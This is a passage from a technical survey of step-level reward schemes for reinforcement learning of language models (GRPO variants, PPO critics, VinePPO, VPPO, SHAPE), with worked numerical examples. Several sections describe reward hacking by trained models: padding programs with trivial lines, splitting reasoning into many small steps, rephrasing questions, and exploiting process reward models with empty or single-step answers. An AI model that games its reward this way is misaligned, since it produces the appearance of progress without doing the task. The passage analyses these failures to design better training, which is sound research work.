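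The scores still come close to passing the test for the choice of the next tactic. Suppose a tactic that Lean accepts has a chance $q$ of leading to a finished proof. Leaving out timeouts, its average score is

$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times (-0.05) = 1.05q - 0.05$$

A rejected tactic scores −0.1. The average therefore ranks tactics almost entirely by their chance of success. The exception is a valid tactic that leads to a dead end. It scores 0.05 more than a rejected tactic, although neither can produce a proof.

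Kim and Yun also tried weighting each tactic by its return, the sum of the scores still to come. This solved 57.5% of MiniF2F problems at pass@64, compared with 59.2% for their main method. They say return-based training was unstable and would need a value function to reduce the noise. A plain sum of these scores would also change the goal by rewarding unnecessary tactics. Every tactic in a successful proof adds 1, so a ten-tactic proof would earn 10 and a three-tactic proof 3. The result is therefore weak evidence against using returns with a better-chosen reward.

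## Step rewards in group-relative estimators

Weighting a token by the rewards still to come works best with a baseline for every prefix, which PPO's critic provides. GRPO has no critic and instead compares each response with others to the same prompt, which rarely share its prefixes. Using step rewards in GRPO therefore requires choosing what to compare each step with and how to combine the scores of many steps into one weight.

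### The original process version

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, already contains a version for step rewards. A process reward model scores every step of every response in the group. The method pools these scores, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde r_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{R})}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{R})}$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the score of step $j$ in response $i$, and $\mathbf{R}$ is the set of all step scores in the group. Each token then gets the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards:

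$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\, e_{i,j} \ge t} \tilde r_{i,j}$$

where $e_{i,j}$ is the position of the last token of step $j$.

This version did better on two maths benchmarks than GRPO with one score per response, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Trained reward models produced both kinds of score, so the result gives little evidence of how step scores would compare with exact checks of the final answer.

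### Fifty trivial lines

Suppose a checker gives 0.1 for every line that runs, and the test runner adds 1 if the program passes. The model writes four programs. One solves the problem in five lines and earns 1.5. Another solves nothing but contains fifty harmless assignments such as `x = 0`, and it earns 5. The other two have ten lines each and don't parse, so they earn nothing.

The table shows the weight on the first token of each program under several rules. Under the DeepSeekMath rule, the reward of 1 for passing is assigned to the last line of the correct program.

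| Rule | Correct, 5 lines | Padded, 50 lines | Each broken program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| GRPO on the sum of all rewards | −0.06 | 1.65 | −0.80 |
| DeepSeekMath's process version | 8.5 | 5.3 | −6.9 |
| GRPO on the outcome plus the average line reward | 1.73 | −0.43 | −0.65 |

With plain sums, training reinforces the padding and slightly discourages the correct program. DeepSeekMath's rule reinforces the correct program, but it still reinforces the padding too. The average of the 75 line rewards is 0.087, so each trivial line's reward is slightly above average, and the fifty small positive scores add up.

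If the two broken programs had run without errors but failed their tests, the average would have been 0.113. Trivial lines would then have been below average, and the first token of the padded program would have received −5.8. Whether padding is rewarded therefore depends on the other programs the model wrote.

The worst case is a group in which no program passes, which is where step rewards should be most useful. If the five-line program fails too, its first token gets 3.0 and the padded program's first token gets 30, although both programs failed and contain only valid lines. DeepSeekMath's loss divides each response's contribution by its length, but with lines of equal length, the average weight per token is still about 15 in the padded program and 1.8 in the short one.

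The trouble comes from subtracting the mean before summing. If $m$ is the mean step score and response $i$ has $K_i$ steps, then leaving out the division,

$$\sum_{j \ge k} (r_{i,j} - m) = \sum_{j \ge k} r_{i,j} \;-\; m\,(K_i - k + 1)$$

The last term isn't a baseline, because the number of remaining steps depends on what the model writes next. It subtracts $m$ for each further step, which penalizes extra steps if $m$ is positive and rewards them if $m$ is negative. A fixed penalty per tactic, like AlphaProof's −1, would cancel out if it were the only reward, since every score would equal the mean.

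### Steps without a counterpart

Subtracting the mean after summing avoids this penalty, but it requires choosing which sums to average. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares the return from turn $t$ of an agent's attempt with the returns of other attempts that reach turn $t$. This is reasonable for the paper's agents, which take at most three to five turns in the settings it lists.

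Comparing returns at the same position makes less sense for lines of code. The third line of one program might sort a list while the third line of another opens a helper function, so a difference between their returns is weak evidence of how good either line is. In the group above, lines 11 to 50 of the padded program have no counterpart. Xu and colleagues leave a return unchanged when only one attempt reaches that turn, so under their rule line 11 would keep its full return of 4.0 from the forty remaining lines. Their own process rewards can't add up to that much, because they cap the total for each attempt at 1.

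### Averages and minimums

Dividing by the number of steps corrects the ranking in the table, but it has done poorly in training. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that combines the average PRM score with the outcome reward and assigns the result to the whole response. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it averaged 31.8% across eight maths benchmarks, compared with 33.7% for ordinary GRPO. It also scored below GRPO with the two other models they trained.

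The method also gives every token of a response the same weight, so averaging may not be the only cause. Still, a model can raise an average by inserting harmless lines before a mistake, a weakness that appeared earlier with Dai and colleagues' line rewards.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the minimum instead. When a PRM helps choose among finished answers, the usual practice is to score each answer by its worst step. Their method, PURE, trains the model on the same quantity. If step $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the return is

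$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

In practice PURE uses a smooth version, which multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores and then sums as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The weights add up to 1, so fifty lines with a reward of 0.1 each still total 0.1. As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, only the worst step counts.

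Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step attempt to rotate a complex number around a point. The first three steps contain only discussion of the problem, and the solution starts at step 4. The table gives the PRM's scores and the resulting weights with $T = 1$, before any baseline is applied.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
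| PRM score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Weight, sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Weight, smooth minimum | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The sum strongly reinforces the three introductory steps and discourages most of the solution, including the correct step 4. A model trained this way learns to discuss problems without solving them. The smooth minimum makes every step less likely and penalizes step 5, the first error, the most. A strict minimum would give steps 1 to 7 the same −0.70, because step 7 has the lowest score.

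Training collapsed almost at once with the sum, but with the minimum it matched the performance of training on verified answers in about 30% of the training steps. The best model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also used about 10% verified rewards, averaged 53.3% on five maths benchmarks.

Using the minimum of the step rewards creates an incentive for fewer steps, the opposite of a sum, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Among the ways models exploited the PRM, Cheng and colleagues list responses with a single step and responses with none, which is what this incentive would produce. They add a token-level baseline to prevent single-step responses.

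The minimum is also less useful when a checker only passes or fails each step. Every proof with a failed tactic then has the same minimum, and the strict rule gives the valid tactics before the error the same weight as the error itself.

### Local scores without summing

Kim and Yun give each tactic only its own score, added to the outcome advantage, so they don't have to decide how to combine steps. Their ablation compares this with using returns, and the table also includes their outcome-only result for STP-Lean.

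| Training | MiniF2F, pass@32 | MiniF2F, pass@64 | ProofNet, pass@32 | ProofNet, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| With returns | 55.3 | 57.5 | 18.1 | 18.6 |
| With local scores | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |

On MiniF2F, adding returns was no better than using no tactic rewards. A possible reason can be seen in the proof with the faulty `omega`, whose four tactics score −0.05, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.10, so their returns are −0.30, −0.25, −0.20 and −0.10. The valid `intro x` gets a larger penalty than `omega` because it comes first. A critic would correct for this by predicting the return at each prefix, but Kim and Yun trained without one.

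Their local scores don't need to be summed because each one already depends on whether the proof succeeded. A score based only on whether Lean accepted the tactic would not reflect what happened later in the proof. Their result therefore supports not summing these particular scores, but it doesn't show that step scores should never be summed.

### Protecting the start of a failed response

When every proof in a group fails, none of Kim and Yun's scores gives any step a positive weight, but Liu and colleagues' method, VPPO, does. It uses a PRM only to find the first error, which they consider a clearer task than scoring every step. VPPO treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error and the steps before it as the good prefix.

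In VPPO, a correct response gets a reward of 1 at its end, and a failed one gets 0.5 at the end of its good prefix. Each token's weight is the reward still to come minus a group baseline. The baseline is the average of the reward still to come, taken first over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. VPPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

If one of four responses is correct and the good prefix makes up 34% of each failed one, the baseline is (1 + 3 × 0.17) / 4 ≈ 0.38. Tokens in the correct response get +0.62, those in the good prefixes +0.12, and those from the errors onwards −0.38. If all four fail, the baseline drops to 0.17, so the good prefixes get +0.33 and the rest −0.17, whereas ordinary GRPO would give every token an advantage of zero.

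If three of the four succeed, however, the baseline is 0.79 and the good prefix gets a weight of −0.29. For stronger models, Liu and colleagues therefore propose setting any negative weight on a good prefix to 0.

The 34% is their own estimate, from 3,000 failed responses, of the average share of steps before the first error. They also tried to show that these prefixes are worth keeping. On 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, all 32 attempts failed, but at least one error-free prefix led to a correct answer when the model continued it 32 times. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because continuing 32 prefixes 32 times each gives the model 1,024 extra attempts. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time from scratch would fail 32 times in a row about 85% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024 more attempts.

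The training results are better evidence. The table gives average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks, and pass@128 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, VPPO | Pass@128, GRPO | Pass@128, VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 35.4 | 49.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 38.0 | 53.3 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, without thinking | 42.9 | 44.8 | 68.1 | 70.6 |

VPPO's gains at pass@128 are at least as interesting as its gains in accuracy, because some training methods make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve without helping it solve new ones. VPPO seems to avoid this. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a sound start keeping its probability even when the rest of the attempt fails. The PRM made each training step only about 10% longer.

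The first version of VPPO still encouraged padding. It identified steps by the labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the model learned to split its work into many small steps. Splitting reduced the penalty for a mistake, because a large step containing a mistake got a negative weight from its first token, but if the model split that step, only the part with the mistake got one. Liu and colleagues then stopped rewarding the end of the good prefix, leaving out as many tokens as there are in the problem statement. This reduced the splitting and improved the results, but they don't claim that the same length will work everywhere.

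Lean could locate the first error without a PRM, and a tactic is a natural step that a model can't redefine by writing "Step 5". But VPPO's bonus changes the goal, since a failed attempt with a good prefix is worth half as much as a success. The bonus would also reinforce valid tactics that don't advance the proof. In the Olympiad proof that Kim and Yun show, the good prefix is mostly nine useless equations, and VPPO would make them more likely whenever the whole group failed.

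### Letting the outcome decide when step scores count

A PRM's mistakes do less harm if its scores are used only in some groups. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both correct and incorrect responses, and uses the PRM only when every response fails. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed in all eight of its responses on 45.6% of MATH prompts and 82.9% of prompts from a harder collection.

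In such a group, VeriGate adds up the PRM's scores from each step to the end, giving one sum per step. It then subtracts the mean of these sums and divides by their standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues tested each part on the smaller model. The figures below are simple averages of their scores on six maths benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6 |
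| Product of PRM scores as the only reward | 10.0 |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all responses fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without summing later scores | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate matters most. Adding it fixes even the crude product of PRM scores, which did far worse than GRPO without it. Step-level weights then add about one point. The paper's headline gain of about 20% is an average of relative gains. In percentage points, the lead over GRPO is 3.0 for this model and 1.6 for one with 7 billion parameters. More than two thirds of the 3.0 comes from one benchmark, AMC. The lead over Dr. GRPO, which needs no PRM, is only 1.2 points.

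Summing later scores helped here but hurt in Kim and Yun's experiment. The results are compatible. A PRM's score for one step is a noisy estimate, and the scores of later steps are further evidence about where that step led. Kim and Yun's scores already include the outcome, so summing them counts the outcome again for every tactic.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the weights don't change if every sum for a prompt shifts or scales by the same amount, and they present this as protection against reward hacking. It doesn't protect against padding, because raising every step's score by the same amount raises a sum more when more steps remain. In the fifty-line group with no correct program, VeriGate's formula would give the first line of the padded program +2.0 and the first line of the valid five-line program −0.7. The gate limits how often this can happen, but it doesn't correct the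 weights when it does.

There is some direct evidence that VeriGate reduces hacking. Agrawal and colleagues trained models on problems that GRPO had failed to solve, then had a second PRM score the responses. The model trained on the product of PRM scores got 0.51 from the training PRM but only 0.03 from the second. VeriGate's model got 0.20 from the training PRM and 0.14 from the second. But both models solved under 2% of the problems, so the higher score from the second PRM didn't come with more correct answers.

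Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, put the gate on the other side. Their model reasons in words before it writes a program, and a trained reward model gives the whole reasoning text one score between 0 and 1. That score counts only if the program passes all its tests:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\, R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The reasoning score counts only when the program is correct. A failed program gets at most 1, for its format, while a correct program in the right format gets at least 2. Without this gate, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while the model's programming stopped improving. Weighting the reasoning score by the share of tests passed also did worse than the gate.

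ReCode averaged 58.5% on a set of coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for GRPO. ReCode's benefit comes from groups where every program passes, which would give GRPO no signal. It adds nothing when every program fails, and it doesn't identify which step was wrong.

Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate that signal, as it can with partial credit for failed attempts. If one response has a reasoning score of 0.62 and the other three have 0.60, the first gets the same advantage as a single success among three failures. A reward model is unlikely to be accurate enough to justify giving a difference of 0.02 that much weight.

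### Normalizing together or separately

A group-relative estimator can combine outcome and step rewards in the same group by adding them and normalizing the total, or by normalizing each and adding the results. Xu and colleagues add them first, with weight $w$ on the outcome reward and $1 - w$ on the process rewards, then compute the returns and normalize them. They train with the outcome reward alone for 50 updates, then draw $w$ at random between 0 and 1 for each prompt.

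The order can matter greatly. For example, four attempts could have total process scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.54, with only the first succeeding.

| Attempt | Outcome | Process score | Add, then normalize | Normalize, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.61 | −1.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.61 | −1.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.51 | 1.15 |

Normalizing the process and outcome rewards separately makes a difference of 0.04 in the process score count as much as the difference between success and failure, so the failed fourth attempt gets as much weight as the successful one. Adding the rewards before normalizing keeps the 0.04 difference small. But it also keeps any bad scaling between the rewards, as in the fifty-line example, where the line rewards overwhelmed the outcome.

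When every attempt in a group has the same outcome, the order makes almost no difference, because the outcome cancels and the division removes the factor $1 - w$, as it removed the small factors on potentials.

A middle option is to subtract a separate baseline from each reward but divide only the outcome part, or neither part, by its standard deviation. Kim and Yun divide only the outcome part, so their tactic scores keep their original scale. Cheng and colleagues divide neither. This seems the safest choice when a checker's scores have a meaningful scale, since it avoids inflating tiny differences, but it requires choosing the scale carefully.

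No experiment in these papers isolates the effect of the order, but Xu and colleagues found that process and outcome rewards worked better together than alone on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% before training, 47.3% after training with process rewards alone, 57.7% with outcome rewards alone and 61.4% with both. Those process rewards came from annotated evidence, which most tasks lack. When the process rewards came from checks that need no annotations, the combined score was 60.2%.

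The gain on code was smaller. On LiveCodeBench, adding the checks raised the score from 48.0% to 49.6% for the smaller model and from 56.6% to 58.5% for the 9-billion-parameter model. The code checks track versions of a program and rerun the agent's own tests, so they reward how the agent works and don't locate faulty lines.

The table pairs types of signal with the rules that seem to suit them. Few of these pairings have been tested directly against the alternatives.

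| Signal | Suitable rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for every valid line | average, or a capped total | padding before a mistake |
| Exact first error, as in Lean | outcome advantage plus a small local score | credit for valid steps that lead nowhere |
| First error found by a PRM | reward for the prefix, except its last stretch | splitting work into more steps |
| PRM score for every step | minimum, or sums only when all responses fail | exploiting the PRM; very short responses under the minimum, padding under sums |
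| Change in estimated chance of success | the change itself, without summing over the response | errors in the estimates |
| Quality score for a whole response | count it only if all tests pass | large weights for tiny differences |
| Checks on an agent's turns | capped total, added to the outcome before normalizing | comparing turns that did different things |

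## Estimating how promising a partial solution is

How much a step changes the chance of success is more informative than whether it passes a check, but checkers don't measure this change. The training system has to estimate the value of the partial solution before and after the step. It can use a critic to predict these values, sample continuations from the model, or compare responses that happen to start the same way. AlphaProof also uses a trained predictor, but combines it with a search that can resume from any partial proof it has already reached.

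### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO usually turns a critic's predictions into token weights with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) presented in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* and used to teach simulated robots to walk. It starts from the one-step difference

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

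Here $s_t$ is the prefix before token $t$, $r_t$ is any reward that arrives with the token, $V$ is the critic's prediction, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, usually 1 for language models. This estimate relies on the critic for everything after the token. A less dependent estimate adds up the actual rewards over the next $k$ tokens and only then uses a prediction. GAE averages these estimates over every $k$, and each extra token of lookahead reduces the weight by a factor $\lambda$. The average simplifies to

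$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

This is the recursive formula from earlier, written out as a sum. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces noise but adds more bias from the critic's errors, and $\lambda = 1$ with no discount gives the reward-to-go minus the prediction. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem, because more samples reduce noise but can't correct a bias. They also note that a discount below 1 biases the update even if the critic is perfect, while $\lambda$ below 1 does so only if the critic is wrong.

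In a long response, $\lambda$ also determines how far back a failure affects earlier tokens. Suppose the critic predicts 0.6 throughout the interval program, despite the bug on line 12. The only nonzero difference is then −0.6 at token 200, where the program fails its tests. If line 12 ends at token 120 and $\lambda$ is 0.95, the last token of that line gets −0.6 × 0.95⁸⁰, or about −0.01. With $\lambda = 1$, every token gets the full −0.6, including those before the bug.

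A step reward that arrives soon after the mistake avoids this dilemma, even if the critic hasn't learned anything. If a checker gives a penalty at the end of line 12, each of the ten tokens in that line gets between 63% and 100% of it, while each token in line 3 gets at most 1%.

Immediate rewards also make the critic easier to train. *Hista and Numca* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which moves each prediction towards the old prediction plus the estimated advantage. With $\lambda = 1$, this target is the reward-to-go. If the only reward comes at the end, every prefix of the failed interval program has the target 0, including the prefix that ends with the correct sorting on line 3. The critic then needs to be trained on many programs to learn that line 12 matters. With a penalty of −1 at line 12, the target is −1 before the line and 0 after it, so the targets from a single program are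 enough to locate the problem.

The benefit depends on how soon the error appears after the mistake. If a loop forgets to increase `count` and the program crashes much later at `total / count`, the critic still has to connect the two. An added penalty can also change the training goal, as earlier examples showed. A safer option is available for Lean proofs written in one go. A failed tactic normally makes the whole proof fail, so the training software can set the value after it to exactly 0 instead of using the critic's estimate.

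### What critics fail to learn

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, tested whether a PPO critic could pick the best of five possible next steps in competition maths problems. They estimated the true value of each partial solution from 256 continuations. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance, even though its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the rewards, which is usually taken as a sign of a well-trained critic. The likely reason is that most of the variance lies between easy and hard problems, so a critic can explain most of it without being able to tell a good step from a bad one.

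More recent evidence supports this. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could at least predict whether the value rises or falls between two points in a response. The critic was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one response, the model incorrectly wrote that an equation's only solution was x = 0. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.04.

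A standard critic predicts the value of each prefix separately. Wang and colleagues instead build the value up from changes, using Bayes' rule. With a 0/1 outcome reward, and as long as the value isn't already 0 or 1,

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

The right-hand side compares how often the token appears in continuations that succeed and in those that fail. The same holds for whole lines. In the median function, `m = s[n//2]` lowered the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.3, so the odds fell by a factor of 21, from 9:1 to 3:7. The line is therefore 21 times as common in continuations that fail as in those that succeed.

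One critic outputs a number for each token, adds these numbers up, and converts the total into a probability. It trains on the same final outcomes as an ordinary critic, with no extra samples or step labels. It raised the overall maths score over PPO by 7.0 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 points for Qwen3-8B-Base.

The critic itself improved much less. When the model writing the responses was held fixed, the new critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss function. The reference directions are estimated from samples, so some are wrong, and even a perfect critic would score below 100%. Still, a gain of two points seems too small to explain the better maths scores. The new critic may help in some other way, for instance by predicting the level of the value more accurately.

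A larger critic doesn't seem to give more accurate estimates. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model, repeating the training ten times at each size. The average error was similar at every size and varied sharply between runs. They argue that a critic that answers in a single pass can do only a fixed amount of sequential computation, which may not be enough to judge a partial solution.

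Their own critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size of the model being trained and its recent average reward, because a stronger model is more likely to succeed from the same prefix. Even GPT-5 predicted values poorly without such information. Models trained with this critic kept improving after those trained with an ordinary critic, or with none, had levelled off. The drawback is that the critic has to generate text for each segment it judges.

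Shan and colleagues also argue that values are safer than process rewards, because an inaccurate baseline doesn't change the average update. That is true with $\lambda = 1$, but with a smaller $\lambda$ a critic that overrates a bug can reinforce it. Starting the critic from a PRM, as Dai and colleagues did, doesn't remove this risk.

### Sampling from every step

VinePPO replaces the critic with samples. After each step of a response, the current model writes $K$ new continuations, usually nine, and the share that succeed is the estimated value. Every token in a step then gets the value after the step minus the value before it. The model doesn't train on the continuations.

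In one example, the model must find a/b when (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is purely imaginary. It has a 40% chance of success at the start and still has 40% after announcing that it will expand the product. Once it writes the expansion correctly, all the sampled continuations succeed, so that step gets +0.6 and every other step gets 0. Most steps in the maths solutions that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined likewise had little or no effect on the outcome.

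VinePPO's update is correct on average even with one continuation per prefix, because errors from fresh samples average out, unlike a critic's. But the update is noisy, and even with nine continuations, the standard error on a change in the probability of success from 0.8 to 0.9 is 0.17. A model with 1.1 billion parameters solved 19.9% of MATH problems when trained with one continuation per prefix, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine.

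The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on the harder MATH.

| Method | 1.1B model: GSM8K | 1.1B model: MATH | 7B model: GSM8K | 7B model: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 44.5 | 17.3 | 75.3 | 36.8 |
| GRPO | 44.6 | 17.8 | 74.8 | 36.4 |
| PPO with a critic | 50.1 | 18.1 | 78.9 | 42.8 |
| VinePPO | 53.4 | 23.0 | 80.1 | 46.0 |

PPO beat GRPO in all four columns, even though its critic could hardly rank steps. The critic was still a better baseline than GRPO's group mean. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the critic's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, whereas the group mean, used as the prediction for every prefix, was off by 0.15. VinePPO's estimates were off by 0.03.

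Each VinePPO update took up to twice as long as a PPO update for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO needed so many fewer updates that it matched PPO's best accuracy in less total time, by a factor of 1.5 for the larger model and 3 for the smaller. It also saves the memory for the critic, about 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. (Singh and colleagues' equal-compute test of sampled continuations is less favourable.)

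Estimation takes more compute as the number of steps and the length of each response grow. If continuations average half the length of a full response, nine continuations from each of ten steps generate as many tokens as 45 full responses. For code, the system must also run the tests on each of the 90 resulting programs.

### Progress for a different model

VinePPO uses the current model's own progress to reduce noise. Setlur and colleagues want step scores to add information, and they prove that the model's own progress can't do that. They weight each step by

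$$Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the current model's chance of success after the step, $A^{\mu}$ is the step's progress for another model, called the prover, and $\alpha$ sets how much the progress counts. If the prover is the current model, then $A^{\pi}$ is $Q^{\pi}$ minus the value before the step. The value before the step is a baseline and cancels on average. What remains is $(1+\alpha)Q^{\pi}$, the ordinary update with a larger step size.

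Using a separate prover changes the update only because each step is credited with its own progress and not with that of later steps. If these scores were summed to the end of the response, they would reduce to the outcome minus a baseline, as in potential-based shaping. Scoring steps separately slightly alters the goal, since it favours steps that help the prover.

A very strong prover isn't useful here. If it can solve the problem from any prefix, its chance of success is always close to 1 and no step changes it much. Rewarding steps by a strong prover's chance of success, rather than by progress, was even worse, because the model learned only to rephrase the question. A very weak prover fails from every prefix, so its chance of success doesn't distinguish between steps either. According to Setlur and colleagues' theorem, a good prover's progress scores should vary widely among the steps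 the model might take, and they shouldn't rank those steps in the opposite order to the current model's own progress.

One way to get such a prover is to let the current model make $K$ attempts and count a success if any attempt is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. If a step raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.10, four attempts raise the chance of success from 0.19 to 0.34, a gain about three times as large as with one attempt. On an easier problem, where a step raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance with four attempts rises only from 0.94 to 0.97. Extra attempts therefore increase the measured progress on hard problems but reduce it on easy ones.

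Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict progress and used it to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Both ended more than 7 points above models trained with outcome rewards alone. The smaller model matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about one-sixth as many training iterations. This comparison leaves out the work of sampling solutions and continuations to train the progress network.

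The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. The models it was helping to train soon became stronger than it was, so they were probably not just imitating a better solver. With many attempts per problem, the smaller model also solved more problems when trained with a prover than when trained on outcomes only. At 64 or more attempts, outcome-only training left it solving fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning.

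### Asking for the answer early

Generating full continuations takes a lot of compute, so *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, April 2026) uses very short ones. It splits a maths solution into segments at points where the model was most uncertain about the next token. At each boundary, it makes the model stop reasoning and answer in at most 16 tokens. It does this several times, and the share of correct answers is the potential $\Phi$.

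If segment $k$ takes the response from potential $\Phi_k$ to $\Phi_{k+1}$, its weight is

$$A_k = R + \alpha\,(\gamma_k \Phi_{k+1} - \Phi_k)$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The discount depends on the segment's length $L_k$:

$$\gamma_k = 1 - (1-\gamma_{\min}) \times \min\left(\frac{L_k}{L_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right)$$

The discount factor falls from 1 for a very short segment to $\gamma_{\min} = 0.9$ for one that reaches the reference length $L_{\text{ref}}$. Before multiplication by $\alpha$, a very short segment that raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.75 earns 0.25, while a long one earns 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.175. If the model can already answer correctly every time, another long segment earns −0.1. If the model can't answer correctly before or after a long segment, the segment earns 0. The method therefore discourages further reasoning mainly when the model is already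 likely to answer correctly. Ai and colleagues call this a "reasoning tax".

Because of this tax, SHAPE deliberately gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Ai and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that every correct response has a higher total reward than any wrong one as long as $\alpha$ is below 0.5. The table compares SHAPE with GRPO on five maths benchmarks.

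| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, SHAPE | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1 | 54.7 | 6,111 | 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6 | 59.4 | 5,416 | 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4 | 77.5 | 9,650 | 7,404 |

Training with eight segments took 1.17 times as much compute as training with one. The models also improved by 2 to 3 points on LiveCodeBench, although they trained only on maths.

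The discount can be too strong. Ai and colleagues point out that an improvement from 7/8 to 1 earns a positive reward only if $\gamma_k$ is above 0.875, and they report that performance collapsed when the minimum $\gamma_k$ was 0.7. They call the collapse mathematically inevitable, but this seems overstated, because a minimum of 0.8 is also below 0.875 and lowered the score on the 2024 AIME by only 0.8 points.

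SHAPE's potential also differs from the value of the prefix, because a solution may be on the right track long before the model can state the answer, and until then its potential stays near 0. The shortcut would work even less well for programs and proofs. Most can't be finished in 16 tokens, so nearly every prefix would have a potential of 0. Ai and colleagues list code generation among the areas where progress is hard to measure.

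### Credit from shared beginnings

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that ordinary GRPO already produces rough value estimates without extra computation. For example, four attempts at the median function might start with the same two lines. Programs A, B and C continue with `m = s[n//2]`. A then corrects `m` for even lengths and passes, while B and C return `m` and fail. Program D handles even lengths differently and passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

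The tokens of `m = s[n//2]` appear in A, B and C after identical prefixes, so their updates add up. The total weight is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, or −1/3 per program. Treating the three programs as continuations of that line gives the same number, since one in three succeeded and (1/3 − 1/2) / 0.5 = −1/3. GRPO thus scores a shared step by the success rate of the responses that contain it, relative to the whole group.

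The proof assumes that each batch is used for only one update, so clipping has no effect, and that the loss weights all tokens equally instead of dividing each response's loss by its length. The responses also need to share exact tokens. In one training run with six responses per prompt, Sullivan and Koller found some overlap in 99.8% of groups, and the shared portion grew during training. But a common opening phrase is enough to count as overlap, and two programs that differ only in the name of their first variable count as sharing nothing after that name.

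Sullivan and Koller see a defect in the way shared steps add up. In the example, the line gets −1/3 three times, so training makes program A's opening less likely although A passed. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides the weight of each token by the number of responses that share it, so the line counts once. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in GAE.)

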